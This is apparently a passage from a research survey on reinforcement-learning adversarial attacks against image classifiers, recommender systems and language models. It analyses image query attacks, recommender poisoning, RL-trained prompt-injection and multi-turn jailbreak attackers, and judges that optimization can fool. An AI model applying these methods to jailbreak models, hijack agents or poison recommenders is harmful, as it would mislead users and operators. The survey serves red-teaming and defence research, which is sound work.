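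The table compares these attacks with Square Attack on images the policies had not trained on. Query counts are averages over successful attacks. The studies allow different amounts of distortion, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Victim and images | Learned attack: success | Queries | Square Attack: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domico and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 315 | 53% | 335 |
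| | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64% | 259 | 61% | 350 |
| | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 28% | 332 | 31% | 344 |
| | ResNet-50, house numbers | 45% | 285 | 48% | 263 |
| | VGG-16, house numbers | 60% | 255 | 48% | 273 |
| | ViT-B/16, house numbers | 32% | 344 | 29% | 262 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 178 | 99.8% | 401 |
| Krone and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 107 | 100% | 147 |
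| | Inception-v3, ImageNet | 99.2% | 239 | 99.6% | 221 |
| | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 100% | 311 | 99.9% | 204 |

Domico and colleagues' policy had a higher success rate than Square Attack in four of their six tests and a lower one in two. It beat Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients using information from earlier queries, in all six tests with far fewer queries. Domico and colleagues claim 17% more success in the abstract and add in the text that this took 31% fewer queries. Those figures come from a variant of the policy that altered the images about 40% more than Square Attack was allowed to. With equal limits on altering the images, the gain in that test was 12 points, with 7% fewer queries.

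Sarkar and colleagues report the largest saving in queries, but their average of 178 probably leaves out most of the model outputs the attack needs. An ImageNet image at the size they used contains 12,544 patches. If testing each patch takes a separate output from the victim model, one round of tests would need about 70 times as many outputs as the reported total. They say the tests add little overhead because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. That holds when the model runs on the attacker's own computer, but a remote service would receive thousands of images.

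The efficiency of Krone and colleagues' learned attack depended on the victim model. It was clearly more efficient on CIFAR-10, against the same model they had used to tune its settings, but on ImageNet, Square Attack needed fewer queries on average against both victims. Against ViT-B/16, the learned attack had a lower median than Square Attack (79 queries, compared with 102) but took much longer on some images. Square Attack's median against Inception-v3 was only 31 queries, compared with 66 for the learned attack, but it averaged more queries on the hardest 5% of images (2,779, compared with 2,069).

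### Keeping altered histories close to normal ones

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to limit how much he changes the input. Domico and colleagues tried one version of their attack that enforces a fixed limit on distortion and another that subtracts a penalty for distortion from the reward. The penalty worked less well because the size of the changes varied widely from victim to victim.

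Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, adjust the penalty during training. Their attack, CREAT, promotes a target item in next-item recommenders through profile pollution, which alters a few entries in real users' histories instead of creating fake profiles. The state is the partly altered history, and the action selects a position where the target item replaces the item the user chose.

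The rewards come from a recommender with fixed parameters, which the attacker either knows or has copied, so feedback is immediate. In the formal version of the task, however, the operator retrains on the altered histories, and the rewards do not measure the effect of that retraining. They measure how much the target item differs from the items around it and how varied those items are. Su and colleagues expect a recommender trained on such histories to associate the target with many different tastes.

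Let A be the expected attack reward and D the expected distance between the altered and original histories. The distance is the cost of transforming one into the other, and it covers both whole histories and short runs of items within them. The policy should maximize A while keeping D below a limit ρ. Su and colleagues combine the two in one objective:

A − δ(D − ρ)

Here δ is the weight of the penalty. A fixed weight may be too weak to restrain the attack or so strong that it cripples it, so they recalculate it at each update. The derivation in their appendix gives

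δ = max(0, (D − ρ + ∇D·∇A) / ‖∇D‖²)

The term D − ρ raises the penalty when the histories have moved too far. The product ∇D·∇A is positive when a stronger attack would also increase the distance, and this raises the penalty before the limit is reached. If the histories are well within the limit, δ is zero and the policy pursues the attack alone. (The formula in the main text has a minus sign before the product, which would relax the penalty just when the attack pushes the histories further away.)

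The constraint's limit, ρ, depends on the policy's own attempts. It equals the average distance in a group of those attempts plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so it rises if all the attempts drift away from normal behaviour. If the multiple is positive, an attempt at the group's average distance always satisfies the limit. The penalty may still discourage large changes, but it doesn't guarantee that an altered history stays within any particular distance of the original.

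Su and colleagues removed the constraint to measure how much it worsened their results. The table gives the hit ratio at 10 for two recommenders on MovieLens-1M and the Amazon beauty data.

| Recommender and dataset | Without constraint | With constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, MovieLens-1M | 0.027 | 0.016 | 42% |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 0.021 | 0.019 | 12% |
| NARM, Beauty | 0.629 | 0.563 | 10% |
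| BERT4Rec, Beauty | 0.746 | 0.689 | 8% |

In three of the four cases, the attack lost about a tenth of its strength. These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's main results, where the complete attack on NARM reached 0.143 on MovieLens-1M and 0.150 on Beauty. Different target items could explain the gap, but the percentages are only a rough guide until someone repeats the test.

In the main results, CREAT had the highest hit ratio in all six combinations of recommender and dataset. Its largest lead was 0.260 against 0.011, and its smallest was 0.263 against 0.243, over a heuristic that inserts the target along with popular items. Su and colleagues call attacks with fake profiles impractical because they need so many accounts, but their own experiments let the attacker tamper with the histories of 10% of real users. On the largest dataset, the attacker would have to break into the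 records of nearly 14,000 people.

### When training pays for itself

The main argument for training a policy against a fixed victim is that the attacker pays for the training once and can then use the policy on any number of inputs. A search starts from nothing every time. Domico and colleagues provide good evidence that such reuse is possible, since their policy's success rate on new images was within about four points of its rate on the training images. Whether it saves queries is a matter of arithmetic. The attacker breaks even after

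training queries ÷ (queries per input for the search − queries per input for the policy)

inputs. Domico and colleagues leave the training queries out of their comparison. They updated the policy 1,200 times, and if each update used 2,048 queries, the default in their software, training took about 2.5 million. In their most favourable test at equal distortion, the policy saved 91 queries per successful attack compared with Square Attack, so the attacker would break even after about 27,000 images. With a saving of 18, as against VGG-16 on house numbers, it would take more than 130,000. In two of the six tests, the policy used more queries than the search and would never break even.

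Training a policy may be more worthwhile against other victims. *PISmith* (2026), an attack on language models, used 32,000 queries including training, the fewest of the methods compared. A policy saves more when each search would otherwise take many queries, and Square Attack already needs few. An attacker could also train on a surrogate and spend no training queries on the victim, as Domico and colleagues suggest, but they didn't test how much the policy's success rate would drop after the transfer.

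The calculation also assumes that the victim model stays fixed long enough. If the operator replaces it after 5,000 images, an attacker who needed 27,000 has wasted most of the effort. Domico and colleagues hypothesize that a trained policy could adapt to a new victim faster than an untrained one could learn, so the trained policy would keep some of its value.

Krone and colleagues avoid the problem because their attack needs no earlier training. It roughly matches Square Attack, which suggests that reinforcement learning can be useful as a search method even when nothing carries over to the next image. Reusable policies now also have to beat a learned search, not just a random one.

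Reprogramming is the clearest case for a reusable policy, regardless of the number of queries. Someone attacking an image knows its true label and can check whether each attempt worked. But when someone uses a reprogrammed classifier to find the origin of a new surname, they don't know the correct answer, so they have no reward to guide a search. They have to learn the policy beforehand from surnames whose origins they know.

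## Experiments on language models: rare success and long conversations

A language model returns text instead of a label or a ranking, so an attacker needs a way to decide whether the text counts as a success before assigning a reward. In a jailbreak, the attacker succeeds if the victim writes something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the victim reads, such as a web page or an email, and succeeds if the victim follows them instead of its user. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the victim is an agent, a language model that can take actions such as sending messages or transferring money.

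Developers look for these weaknesses by red teaming, which means attacking a system to find and fix its faults. People can do this by hand, but the work is slow and expensive. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, and *DiveR-CT* (2024) credits them with pioneering the approach. The trained attackers tended to find a few attacks that worked and repeat them. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* therefore adds a reward for novelty, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, argue that developers need varied attacks to build a defence against many kinds. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, however, automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. To get attacks that are both varied and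 effective, Beutel and colleagues split the task in two in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first generate a varied set of goals, each with its own test of success, and then train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given, so repeating one successful attack earns little reward on the other goals.

### Single messages and conversations

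*Learning to Inject* (Xin Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes writing a prompt injection as a Markov decision process. The state is the attacker's goal, the user's task and the text written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition rule adds it to the text. The reward comes only when the message is complete and the victim has responded.

Like the three-item fake profile, the message is really one decision, because the victim does nothing until it is finished.

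Attacking a model through conversation is a true sequential decision problem, because the victim replies after every message, the attacker cannot fully predict the reply, and the reply becomes part of what the victim reads next. The attacker may need a different third message after a hesitant answer in the second turn than after a flat refusal.

Against a well-defended model, the main obstacle for single messages is sparse reward. Conversations add delayed reward.

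### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most of the recent attacks use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers also use to improve language models at mathematics and programming. It is a policy-gradient method that does without a critic. The policy makes K attempts at the same task, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

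rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in ten succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The success then gets a credit of 3 and each failure gets −0.33. Every token in a message gets the same credit as the message, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

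If all ten attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every credit is zero, so the attacker has used ten queries and has no success to learn from. The credits are also zero if all ten succeed, but this matters less to the attacker because the attacks are already working.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group is useful, meaning that it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the probability is

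1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

The first term subtracted is the chance that all K attempts fail, and the second is the chance that they all succeed. With groups of ten, only about 1% of groups are useful when s = 0.001, compared with about 89% when s = 0.2. Larger groups don't help the attacker find successes any faster. At s = 0.001, a group of 100 is useful nearly 10% of the time, but it takes ten times as many queries.

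The value of s varies between tasks, and Yin and colleagues average the formula over all of them. This variation affects how many groups are useful. If every task has a success rate of 2%, about 18% of groups of ten are useful. If a tenth of the tasks have a rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is still 2%, but only 9% of groups are useful, and the attacker keeps learning from the same few tasks.

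### Three remedies for rare success

AutoInject, the attack in *Learning to Inject*, adds a reward that differs between attempts even when they all fail. A second language model compares each new message with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. AutoInject adds this estimate to the reward for actual success. It can also add a reward for leaving the user's own task intact, if the attacker can observe that.

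This is reward shaping, but without the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. The comparing model does not query the victim, so a message that looks promising but fails still earns a bonus. Chen and colleagues adjust the bonus's weight during training so that it does not outweigh real successes once they appear.

The AutoInject paper tests the parts of its method on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The table gives attack success rates.

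| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no comparisons | 90.5% | 17.4% |
| Comparisons only | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Training only | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Both | 97.7% | 36.6% |

Against the weaker victim, an untrained language model succeeded in nine cases out of ten by trying repeatedly, so reinforcement learning could add little. Against the stronger victim, the full method doubled the success rate. The comparisons alone helped very little there, but they added almost 12 points once the policy could learn from them.

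AutoInject trains separately on each case and can query the victim model up to 260 times, so these rates measure success within that limit, not on the first attempt. Across all of AgentDojo, it succeeded 58% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% on GPT-4.1-nano and 11% on GPT-5-nano. The messages it found did not always work on other models. With one fixed goal, messages trained on GPT-5-nano succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but less than 8% of the time on three other models.

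*PISmith* keeps the plain reward of 1 or 0 and changes how the policy learns from it. The researchers found that ordinary GRPO fails in two ways when success is rare. The policy writes more and more messages like the few that happened to work, until it stops exploring. It also learns mostly from failures, each of which shows only that one wording didn't work.

To keep the policy exploring, they reward it for varied writing. This bonus grows when successes are rare and stops once the writing is varied enough, because rewarding variety too much produces gibberish. They also give successes extra weight while they are rare. GRPO already does this to some extent. In the example with one success in ten, the success gains nine times as much credit as each failure loses, so the total gain equals the total loss. The extra weight makes the gain larger than the loss.

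The researchers tested both changes against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, ordinary GRPO succeeded on 5% of single attempts. Adding only the extra weight raised this to 9%, adding only the variety bonus raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. The extra weight evidently helps little until the policy is varied enough to produce some successes. The policy had trained on only 100 examples from one of the benchmarks, so most of the test was on unfamiliar tasks.

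Neither change helps much if no attempt ever succeeds, because there is no success to give extra weight to and more varied writing only produces more varied failures. When Yin and colleagues trained the PISmith attacker directly against either of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker's success rate was 0%, even with ten attempts per case.

The remedy is a curriculum, in which the attacker trains on easier victims before the hard one. The tasks and the training method stay the same throughout. Trained this way, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. On single attempts, the rates were 69.6% and 18.3%.

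The attacker that reached 93.8% had scored 87.5% after training on Luna, before it received further training. Both headline figures also include the tasks on which the attacker had practised, about a third of the 560 cases. Without those tasks, the success rates within ten attempts are about 93% and 39%, so most of the ability carried over to new tasks.

Some easy victims are poor practice for attacking harder ones. With a different easy victim, the attacker learned to beat that model but then succeeded against the harder one, Luna, only 1.4% of the time instead of 87.5%. Yin and colleagues conclude that after each stage the attacker must already succeed occasionally against the next victim.

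Yin and colleagues measured how often candidate attackers succeeded before training them on Terra. One failed in all 1,800 attempts, and after training it succeeded within ten attempts only 1.6% of the time. Another succeeded in 1.9% of attempts before training and reached 45.0% afterward. They acknowledge that 1,800 failures do not prove success is impossible. The first attacker's true success rate could be as high as about one in 600, but even then fewer than 2% of groups of ten attempts would contain a success and so be useful for training.

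The second attacker's successes were also clustered. If they had been spread evenly over the tasks, about 17% of groups of ten would have contained a success, but only 6.1% did (11 tasks out of 180). Training still worked, so an attacker can start with successes on very few tasks.

The trained attacker also succeeded against six victim models it had not been trained on, in 22% to 95% of cases within ten attempts. The untrained attacker had almost never succeeded against them. Further training against one of the six, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, raised the attacker's success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%, and it still reached 73.9% on version 1.3 without further training. Replacing the victim model does not necessarily force the attacker to start again, as Domico and colleagues had suggested for image attacks.

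A curriculum takes many queries and needs suitable victim models to train against. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model of the same family. Their existing attacker succeeded against it in 7.3% of cases. They note that OpenAI has reported success against frontier models with an internal attacker, GPT-Red, but has not released details of how it was trained.

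### Planning a conversation on two levels

*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) applies hierarchical reinforcement learning to conversations, dividing the attacker's decisions between two policies. The high-level policy reads the conversation and the attacker's goal, then produces a short guide to the style or direction of the next message. The low-level policy reads the conversation and the guide, but not the goal, and writes the message token by token. In a five-turn conversation, the high-level policy has five decisions to learn about, while a token-by-token policy might have several hundred.

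The reward comes from a guard model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. After each turn, the high-level policy receives

(harm in the victim's reply) − (harm in the attacker's message)

The subtraction favours innocent-looking messages that draw out harmful replies. A critic allows training to reinforce messages that achieve nothing immediately but prepare for later ones.

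The low-level policy needs credit for individual tokens. The program blanks out one or two tokens at a time and asks the guard model to score the exchange again. Suppose the full exchange earns 0.7 and the same exchange without a certain word earns 0.4. That word then gets a credit of 0.3. (The full reward also includes a term for following the guide.)

This is much finer-grained than giving every token the same credit, and it needs no further queries to the victim. But the program keeps the victim's original reply when it removes a word, so the calculation measures how much the word affects the guard model's score for the exchange, not whether the victim would have replied differently without it.

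In a later version of the study, Belaire and colleagues tested the attack on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a harmful reply within five turns of one conversation. When the models received the whole conversation, the attack succeeded in 62.5% of cases on Llama and 41.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. When they received only the latest message, the rates were 75.2% and 35.0%. Most competing attacks did worse when the models received the whole conversation, some far worse. Testing on a model that receives only the latest message can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it is.

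Both levels contributed to the result. On Llama, the success rate fell from 75.2% to 47.0% when only the low-level policy was trained, and to 40.7% when only the high-level policy was. A low-level policy with no guide reached 31.2%. Belaire and colleagues write that even the versions with one trained level beat the competing attacks, but two of those attacks scored higher, at 65.0% and 50.5%, in what appears to be the same test.

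The 75.2% in that comparison matches the result for a victim that sees only the latest message, where long-term planning should matter least. A more informative test allowed up to 30 turns and used a victim that read the whole conversation. On Llama, the two-level attack succeeded in 95% of cases and the low-level policy alone in 35%. The guides did not need to be inventive on Llama, where a high-level policy that chose from a small set of ready-made guides scored 96%. On GPT-4o, that policy scored 43.5%, compared with 55.0% for one that wrote its own guides.

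### Branching conversations

Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, deal with delayed reward by trying several continuations of the same conversation. In their attack, DialTree, the policy writes a few alternative messages at each turn, and the victim's answer to each one starts a new branch. The program removes branches that are badly formatted or off topic, then discards others at random if too many remain. Each remaining path from the first message to the last counts as one conversation, which earns a reward of 1 if a guard model finds any of the victim's replies harmful and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains the policy by comparing the rewards of these paths.

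Branching lets the program credit an opening separately from the message that follows it, as an invented example shows. An attacker tries two openings, A and B, and follows each with two different second messages. Both conversations that begin with A fail, and one of the two that begin with B succeeds. GRPO gives the successful conversation a credit of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Opening B appears in one success and one failure, so its total is 1.15, while the total for A is −1.15. The second message that led to success gets the full 1.73, and the alternative gets −0.58. If the four conversations had been unrelated, the program would have given the successful opening and the successful second message the same credit.

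GRPO can also penalize parts of an output that didn't cause the failure. DialTree's policy has to write in a fixed format, which it learned beforehand from several hundred example conversations. Most early attacks failed, and training made everything in them less likely, including the formatting. Soon more than 70% of the policy's outputs were invalid. Guo and colleagues solved this by exempting the formatting from the penalty when an attack fails, while still reinforcing it when an attack succeeds.

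The policy trained against one small open model with a billion parameters. Guo and colleagues then tested it on 12 other models, in single conversations of up to five turns without branching. It succeeded in 81.5% of cases on average, and in 71% on Claude Sonnet 4. Before reinforcement learning, the policy had averaged about 37%, and only 1.5% on Claude, so the examples it learned from explain some of its success but not most of it.

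This much transfer from such a weak victim is surprising, given that an unsuitable easy victim helped so little in the curriculum study. Several differences between the tests could explain it. DialTree's attacker can adjust its approach after each reply, and its victims are older. Its jailbreaks succeed if a judge finds the reply harmful enough, whereas attacks in the curriculum study succeeded only if the agent carried out one particular action.

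In a smaller version of the experiment, Guo and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested the result on three victims. The average success rate was 76% for the full method and 66% without branching. Branching without pruning kept useless conversations in the tree and reached only 51%, which was worse than not branching at all. The ten-point gain from branching is not large compared with the noise in training. When Guo and colleagues repeated the training of DialTree five times, the standard deviation on individual proprietary victims ranged from 3 to 11 points. However, branching also helped in a wider comparison with ten victims, by about nine points on average.

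The success rate rose as Guo and colleagues increased the conversation limit from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. They suspect that a single reward at the end becomes too sparse and delayed to guide such a long attack. In 26% of cases, the victim's first reply was already harmful, so no further turns were needed.

### When a judge supplies the reward

In AgentDojo, a program can check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, but judging a jailbreak means reading the reply and deciding whether it is harmful. Training produces too many replies for people to read, so a classifier or another language model judges them, and its mistakes become part of the reward.

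These mistakes do the most damage when real success is rare. Suppose a judge recognizes every real success but also counts 2% of failures as successes. If one attempt in five succeeds, 1,000 attempts produce 200 correct rewards and 16 mistaken ones. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, they produce one correct reward and about 20 mistaken ones. A policy trained on those rewards will mostly learn to fool the judge. Remedies that give extra weight to rare successes will also reinforce the mistakes, because both are scored as successes.

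This judge's false positives inflate test results in the same way. If researchers count an attack as successful when the judge flags any of ten attempts, they will record a success in 18% of cases where all ten failed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how often judges are wrong. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open models, collected human ratings of 6,642 replies, and used four common judges to rate the same replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

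The result does not mean that judges are this bad at everything. People rated only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out all the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. But those flagged replies are exactly the ones that would have earned an attacker a reward. By the study's counts, people found 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts appear to be the wrong way round.)

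One of the five attacks makes many random changes to a request until a judge flags a reply. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Another attack uses a policy-gradient method to optimize a judge's score directly. On the replies it drew from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge rated a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The figure was 64% for the version of the attack that does not use a judge's score. This gap would be expected if optimization finds replies that the judge scores wrongly, but one judge and one victim model are too few to confirm this. People also did not find the replies consistently more harmful as the attacks continued optimizing.

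Judges can also give rewards too easily in other areas. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges meant to check reasoning problems often rewarded answers with no real content.

Guo and colleagues name reward exploitation as a limitation of DialTree. The guard model that supplied its rewards flagged 27% of harmless requests in one test and 7% in another. The researchers therefore measured the final success rate with a different judge, GPT-4o, and counted only replies that got its highest rating for harm. Three of the researchers also rated 132 exchanges. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.75, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This agreement is reassuring, although independent raters would have been better.

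A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and a reply that fooled all the other judges usually fooled the remaining one too. GPT-4o was not among the judges in that study, so its errors may overlap less with those of DialTree's guard model. Belaire and colleagues' main text does not name a separate judge for their tests. In their experiments, training with better guard models generally produced more successful attackers, with success rates from 62% to 75%. If a similar guard model also measured success, some of that gain could come from a closer match between the guard models used for training and testing.

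Judges do much better when the question has a clear answer. *PISmith* used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether an attack on its 13 benchmarks had achieved a specified task, which is easier than deciding whether a reply is harmful. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching models that cheat on programming problems, GPT-5 had only one false positive on the unambiguous problems and missed no known cheating. The researchers expect judges to have more difficulty with larger programs and more complex goals, where others have already had less success using them.

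## Comparisons with gradient-based and heuristic attacks

Even a success rate from a reliable judge doesn't show that the attacker needed reinforcement learning, because a simpler attack might have done just as well. Heuristic and gradient-based attacks are the older options for poisoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sorts work on attacking recommenders into three families, listing six heuristic works, eight gradient-based ones and three that use reinforcement learning. Very few studies test all three families on the same victim with the same number of fake accounts.

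### Rules for filling a fake profile

In a promotion attack, every fake profile contains the target item, usually with the highest rating. The heuristics differ in how they choose the profile's other items, called filler. Filler makes the account look like a customer's and links the target to items that real customers like. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, includes four standard rules for choosing it.

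- A random attack draws its filler from the whole catalogue.
- An average attack also draws at random but gives each item its average rating, so the attacker has to know those averages.
- A bandwagon attack uses popular items. If half of a bookshop's customers own the same thriller, a profile that pairs it with the target suggests to the recommender that thriller readers like the target too.
- A segment attack uses items from the target's own category, to reach the customers most likely to want it.

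These rules need no queries and almost no computing, and they work for any target. However, they do not adapt to how the victim responds. A bandwagon attacker keeps adding the thriller even if thriller readers never see the target. In their survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) add that a defender who works out the pattern can detect the profiles.

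### Optimizing ratings through the victim's training

A gradient-based attacker directly solves the nested problem of choosing fake data while allowing for the operator's training on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, worked this out for matrix factorization. (This is Bo Li, not the Li of the federated learning study.)

Matrix factorization gives each user a short list of numbers u and each item a list v of the same length. The predicted rating is u·v, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. Training chooses the lists that minimize

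Σ (r − u·v)² + λ × (total size of the lists)

Here r is a known rating, the sum covers all known ratings, real and fake, and λ is a penalty that keeps the numbers small. The attacker looks for fake ratings that maximize a utility R of the fitted model. An attacker who wants to promote an item can set R to the sum of its predicted ratings over all genuine users. The attacker can also subtract the disturbance to every other prediction from R, so that the item rises while the rest of the system looks normal.

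The attack starts from random fake ratings and fits the model. It then calculates how R would change with each fake rating, moves each one slightly in the direction that raises R, and resets any that fall outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. It refits the model and repeats these steps until the ratings settle.

The difficult step is the derivative, because a fake rating affects R only through a whole training run. Li and colleagues use the fact that at the end of training the loss is at a minimum, so its derivative is zero. If the users' lists stay fixed, that condition gives a formula for the item's list v, and raising fake user f's rating of the item by one star changes v by

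(λI + Σ u uᵀ)⁻¹ u_f

The sum runs over everyone who rated the item, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse keeps an item with many ratings from moving far, much as it does in LOKI's influence function.

In the simplest case, each list is a single number. Suppose λ is 1 and nine genuine users, each with the number 1, have rated the target. If the fake user's number is also 1, each extra star it gives the target raises the predicted rating for each genuine user by 1/(1 + 9 + 1), or about 0.09. If the fake user's number is 2, the gain is 2/(1 + 9 + 4), or about 0.14. The attacker can influence that number through the fake user's other ratings, so the filler also affects the gain. With 999 genuine ratings instead of nine, the first gain drops to about 0.001.

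All of this requires knowing the victim's learning algorithm and parameters. Li and colleagues admit that this assumption "seems extreme" but defend it as a way to measure the worst case.

### From continuous values to whole items

Gradients are hard to apply to purchases because they describe small changes, and an account either buys a book or doesn't. Li and colleagues avoid most of this problem by choosing each fake user's items at random and optimizing only the ratings. This works on a site with star ratings, though a 3.4 has to be rounded to a 3. If the target system records only clicks, there are no ratings to optimize, so the attack consists entirely of choosing items.

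*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) addresses the choice of filler items. The hit ratio changes only when the target enters or leaves a user's recommendation list, so it has no useful derivative, and the attack uses a smooth loss instead. It trains a surrogate to behave like an already poisoned recommender, uses it to predict a fake user's ratings, and selects filler items based on those predictions. It then adjusts each item's chance of selection before building the next fake user. On MovieLens-1M, the attack's hit ratio for randomly chosen targets was 0.0099, about 1.2 times that of the best competing attack.

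Converting a continuous solution into whole items can undo the optimization. Suppose an attacker can add one more item to a profile. Items A and B help only as a pair, while item C helps by itself. If fractions are allowed, half of A plus half of B might score 4 and C might score 3, so the optimizer chooses the halves. Rounding then leaves only A, which scores 0 without B. Changsheng Wang and colleagues describe this loss of information as a general weakness of gradient-based attacks.

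A reinforcement learning policy chooses whole items from the start, so its output does not need to be rounded. This is probably its clearest technical advantage over gradient-based attacks, although the policy has to search a very large catalogue.

| | Heuristic | Gradient-based | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | The catalogue, and for some rules popularity, categories or average ratings | The victim's parameters, data for a surrogate, or enough queries to copy the victim | Spy users' lists, or data for a simulator |
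| Queries to the victim | None | None with a surrogate, many to make a copy | 25 readings for one KGAttack run, probably hundreds for DRLAttack, none with a simulator |
| Computing cost | Negligible | Repeated training of a surrogate | Many practice attacks, each with a retraining or an estimate of one |
| Discrete actions | Uses whole items | Optimizes continuous values, then converts them | Chooses whole items, but needs trees or groups for a large catalogue |
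| Reuse on new targets | The same rule works for any target | Needs a new optimization, but can keep the surrogate | One policy can serve many targets, but recommender studies rarely test it on unseen ones |
| Ease of detection | Easiest once the defender knows the rule | Varies with the detector and with any limit on odd behaviour | Little comparable evidence |

The evidence on detection is mixed even for the older families. *RecAD* includes FAP, a detector that propagates suspicion scores through the network of users and items. FAP caught 97% of the fake users from a segment attack but only 18% of those from AIA, an attack that optimizes profiles on a surrogate model. A detector trained on labelled examples of fake users caught 90% and 91%, respectively. The optimized profiles were therefore harder to detect only when the defender had no examples of them.

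### Missing comparisons

LOKI's large gain was over random and popular filler, and KGAttack's baselines were simple rules and other learned attacks. Neither paper compares its method with gradient-based attacks. An obvious reason is that the classic ones need the victim's parameters. This is a fair reason for KGAttack, whose attacker sees little more than public facts about items and the spy users' lists. It is less convincing for LOKI, whose attacker has every user's history and trains several surrogates on it, which is all that a gradient-based attack on a surrogate would need.

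Comparing scores across papers can't fill the gap, because the same heuristic can look strong in one experiment and useless in another. In the KGAttack experiments, pairing the target with random filler raised its hit ratio on MovieLens-1M from zero to nearly a half when it competed with 100 random films. In *RecAD*'s tests on the same dataset, a random attack left the target worse off than no attack.

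The table shows *RecAD*'s hit ratios at 50. The heuristic attackers had access to all the training data, and AIA had 20% of it.

| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| Bandwagon | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Segment | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.068 |
| AIA | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.428 |

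On the first two datasets, all four heuristics lowered the target's hit ratio, possibly because fake users also promote their filler items, which compete with the target for places in the list. AIA raised the hit ratio on all three datasets with a fifth of the data, which is decent evidence that optimizing on a surrogate helps. But its lead depends on the length of the list. In the top ten on Amazon games, AIA scored 0.044, the segment attack scored 0.040, and two attacks based on generative networks scored over 0.16.

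The paper mentions reinforcement learning as the usual approach when the attacker has only spy users, but its comparison includes no such attack. Zongwei Wang and colleagues built a larger library, ARLib, with 15 attacks, partly to standardize comparisons.

### Pairing the target with a trigger

*IndirectAD* combines a heuristic with gradient-based optimization. The attacker finds a trigger, an item that is easier to promote than the target, and puts both in the same fake profiles. He then optimizes those profiles on a surrogate model so that promoting the trigger also promotes the target. The attack requires part of the training data but no queries to the victim.

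The attack was designed for very small numbers of fake accounts. On Amazon book data, fake profiles equal to 0.1% of users raised the target's hit ratio at 20 from zero to 1.14% among a group of users with similar tastes. The hit ratio stayed at zero under the only competing attack from outside the study, which *RecAD* calls AIA. The percentages are consistent with 12 of 1,050 users seeing the target, or roughly one viewer for each of the attacker's ten fake accounts.

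The trigger accounts for a good part of this. When the attacker chose it by a simple measure of popularity among the target users, the hit ratio was 0.53%, almost half the full result. Choosing it by optimization means testing candidates on the surrogate, which took 3.4 hours for all 20,679 books. Testing only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

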